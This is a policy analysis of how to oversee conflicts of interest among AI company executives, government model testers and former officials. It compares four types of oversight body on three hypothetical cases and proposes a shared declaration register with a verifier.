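Australia has gone furthest towards creating a new statutory authority. On 10 November 2026 its government announced plans for an AI regulator that could impose "significant penalties". Developers would have to manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations and report incidents quickly, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). None of the announced duties covers the private interests of executives or evaluators, but the government has not yet published a draft law and could still add such a duty.

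Amodei wants a US agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block unsafe models. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to reach a final vote. He thinks overriding a presidential veto, which would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, would be much harder.

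Sacks has called Amodei's latest plan "regulatory capture" because large developers can afford its fixed costs and small ones can't, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). That worry is reasonable for audits and model tests, but it applies less to declarations, since a start-up with five senior staff would file only five forms.

An American agency would also be less independent than HATVP. Thomas points out that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, and he thinks a private board would offer better protection. The protection is only partial, because the president would still control whichever agency approved the board's rules.

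Existing regulators can start work without a new law. The FTC has opened an investigation into several AI companies and is expected to compel documents and testimony from executives, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Its main power is over unfair and deceptive practices, so it might act if a developer advertised an evaluation as independent while hiding a stake in the evaluator. An executive's undeclared shares in a supplier, however, would not normally deceive consumers.

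The government's testing centre has the most relevant technical knowledge but cannot punish anyone. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes how the centre has also stopped publishing its research. Congress began asking why in August.

Company committees are the option developers have chosen. Under the accord six companies signed at the White House in September, each should have an independent board committee to oversee its internal and external audits. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a first committee meeting by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. But the accord sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains. It also leaves open who the auditors will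 be. Its four layers of control are about models, so a committee could fully comply without checking what its chief executive owns.

### How the four compare

| | Statutory authority | Supervised industry body | Existing regulators | Company committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Usually needs a new law | Needs a new law to bind every developer | Already in place, field by field | Company law and contracts |
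| Access to information | As wide as the law allows, possibly including bank records | Members' records only | Strong legal demands, usually after suspicion arises | Best view of the company's deals, little outside it |
| Independent budget and appointments | Good with fixed terms and funding, weaker in the US | Depends on the board and on who pays | Varies, but governments usually control both | Weak, since the company pays |
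| Expertise | Strong on declarations, weaker on AI | Strong on AI | Strong in each regulator's own field | Strong on the company's own work |
| Sanctions | Fines and orders, if the law provides them | Fines and bans, open to appeal | Fines, lawsuits and sometimes prosecution | Discipline and dismissal |
| Reach across borders | Companies that sell in the country | The same, if membership is compulsory | Varies by law | The company's staff everywhere |

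The statutory authority looks best suited to checking declarations, if a legislature gives it enough power and money. The company committee is the only one that could stop a bad deal on the day someone proposes it. The committee also has the widest reach, because an employment contract can cover staff in any country.

National bodies can control foreign models more easily than foreign executives. Thomas would make foreign developers follow an American body's rules without giving them a vote, and would stop US cloud companies from offering models that fail. That could keep a Chinese model off American servers, but it would not reveal which suppliers the developer's chief executive owned. Cooperation between regulators might help uncover such interests. Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to build a coalition of regulators, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, planned to outline his ideas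 at the G20 meeting in Florida in December 2026.

### The three cases

Suppose an AI developer's chief executive owns 20% of a company bidding to supply the developer with cooling equipment. A statutory authority could order her to stand aside from the decision if the law made her declare the stake and gave the authority a list of bidders. Australia's regulator, as announced, would have no reason to ask for the declaration or the list. An industry body could punish her for hiding the stake, but it could not demand the cooling company's list of shareholders to find a stake held through a relative. The SEC would require disclosure if the developer sold shares to the public, but that would probably happen long after the contract was signed.

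The board committee knows who is bidding and could remove her from the decision at once. But the committee will fail to act if she doesn't disclose her conflict of interest, or if its members are afraid to confront her.

**The tester** works for the government and receives a job offer from a developer while he is testing its model. Existing rules are strongest in this case. In the US, he could face prosecution if he knowingly kept testing the model after starting to negotiate. But the rules depend on him to report the offer, and his ethics office cannot see the developer's recruitment records. A statutory authority that covered only developers could forbid the company to approach him, but would have no power over him. One that also covered officials, as HATVP does, could deal with both him and the company.

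An industry body could make its members promise not to recruit people who are testing their models, but without government supervision the promise might break antitrust law. If a developer offers a tester a job, its own committee could learn of the offer before anyone in government does. But the company may want to hire the tester, and it has no duty to tell the tester's employer.

**The former minister** left office eight months ago and now coaches a developer's staff for a monthly fee. A statutory authority such as HATVP could block the job or set conditions, but would struggle to check whether she kept to them. Existing British rules have the same weakness, and American ones would mostly let her coach. An industry body could require developers to report what they pay former officials, and fine any developer that helped an official break a condition. It could not set the conditions, and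 unless its rule covered indirect payments, a developer could avoid reporting by paying her through a law firm. A company committee could turn her down, but it has no obvious reason to refuse help that is legal.

In all three cases, the relevant information is split. The developer knows about the bidders, the job offer and the monthly fee, while somebody else knows about the stake, the test or the conditions.

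### One register, separate decisions

A mixed design would bring those facts together and leave decisions with the bodies that already make them. Developers would give a single verifier their senior staff's declarations, a list of the companies they deal with or are negotiating with, and records of their payments to evaluators and former officials. They would also tell the verifier before offering a job to a government tester. Governments would supply the conditions they had set for former officials and, in confidence, the names of people testing models.

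The verifier would look for matches and send each one to whoever had the authority to act:

1. The chief executive's stake would go to the developer's independent directors.
2. The tester's job offer would go to the head of his institute.
3. The former minister's fee would go to the body that set her conditions.

Each would have, say, 14 days to reply with a decision and a reason. The verifier would publish the parts that concerned the public, such as the stake and who took the decision in the chief executive's place. If no answer came, the verifier would refer the case to a regulator that could impose a fine.

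The first two cases would improve a lot. The directors would hear of the stake before negotiations went far, and the institute would learn of the offer even if the tester said nothing. The former minister's case would improve less, because her overseers would know who was paying her but still not what she said in private.

Such a verifier need not be large. If six developers each had 50 people file, it would receive 300 declarations a year. If each took ten times as long to check as a French official's, the work would equal about 3,000 of HATVP's checks, roughly half of what it did in 2025 on a budget of €12.7 million. That suggests the verifier would cost about €6.6 million a year, or €1.1 million for each developer, not much more than Thomas expects one good engineer to cost. American salaries would raise this estimate, but leaving out the part of HATVP's budget that pays for its other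 duties would lower it.

The design also carries less antitrust risk than most joint schemes, because each developer would still make its own decisions. The verifier would have to keep each developer's suppliers and negotiations secret from the others, since sharing this information could restrain competition.

The most serious danger is a leak. The register would be a target for hackers because it would hold details of executives' wealth and unfinished deals, and the names of government testers. The verifier should delete lists of negotiations once it has checked them. Instead of keeping a full list of testers, it could ask a government department whether a particular person is testing a model. That would also help in countries where the law stops departments from sharing officials' confidential forms.

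A single verifier could also miss things or come under pressure from the developers that paid for it. These risks would be smaller if its fees were fixed, the developers could not choose or dismiss its head, and the separate bodies could start their own cases. But without a law, the verifier could not search bank records for hidden holdings, and the directors could ignore its warning.

Developers could set up most of these rules by contract now, but those with a lot to hide would be the least likely to sign. Thomas suggests that the US government buy only AI that meets approved safety standards. The government could also require its AI suppliers to take part in the register, though this would put no pressure on developers that don't want government contracts.
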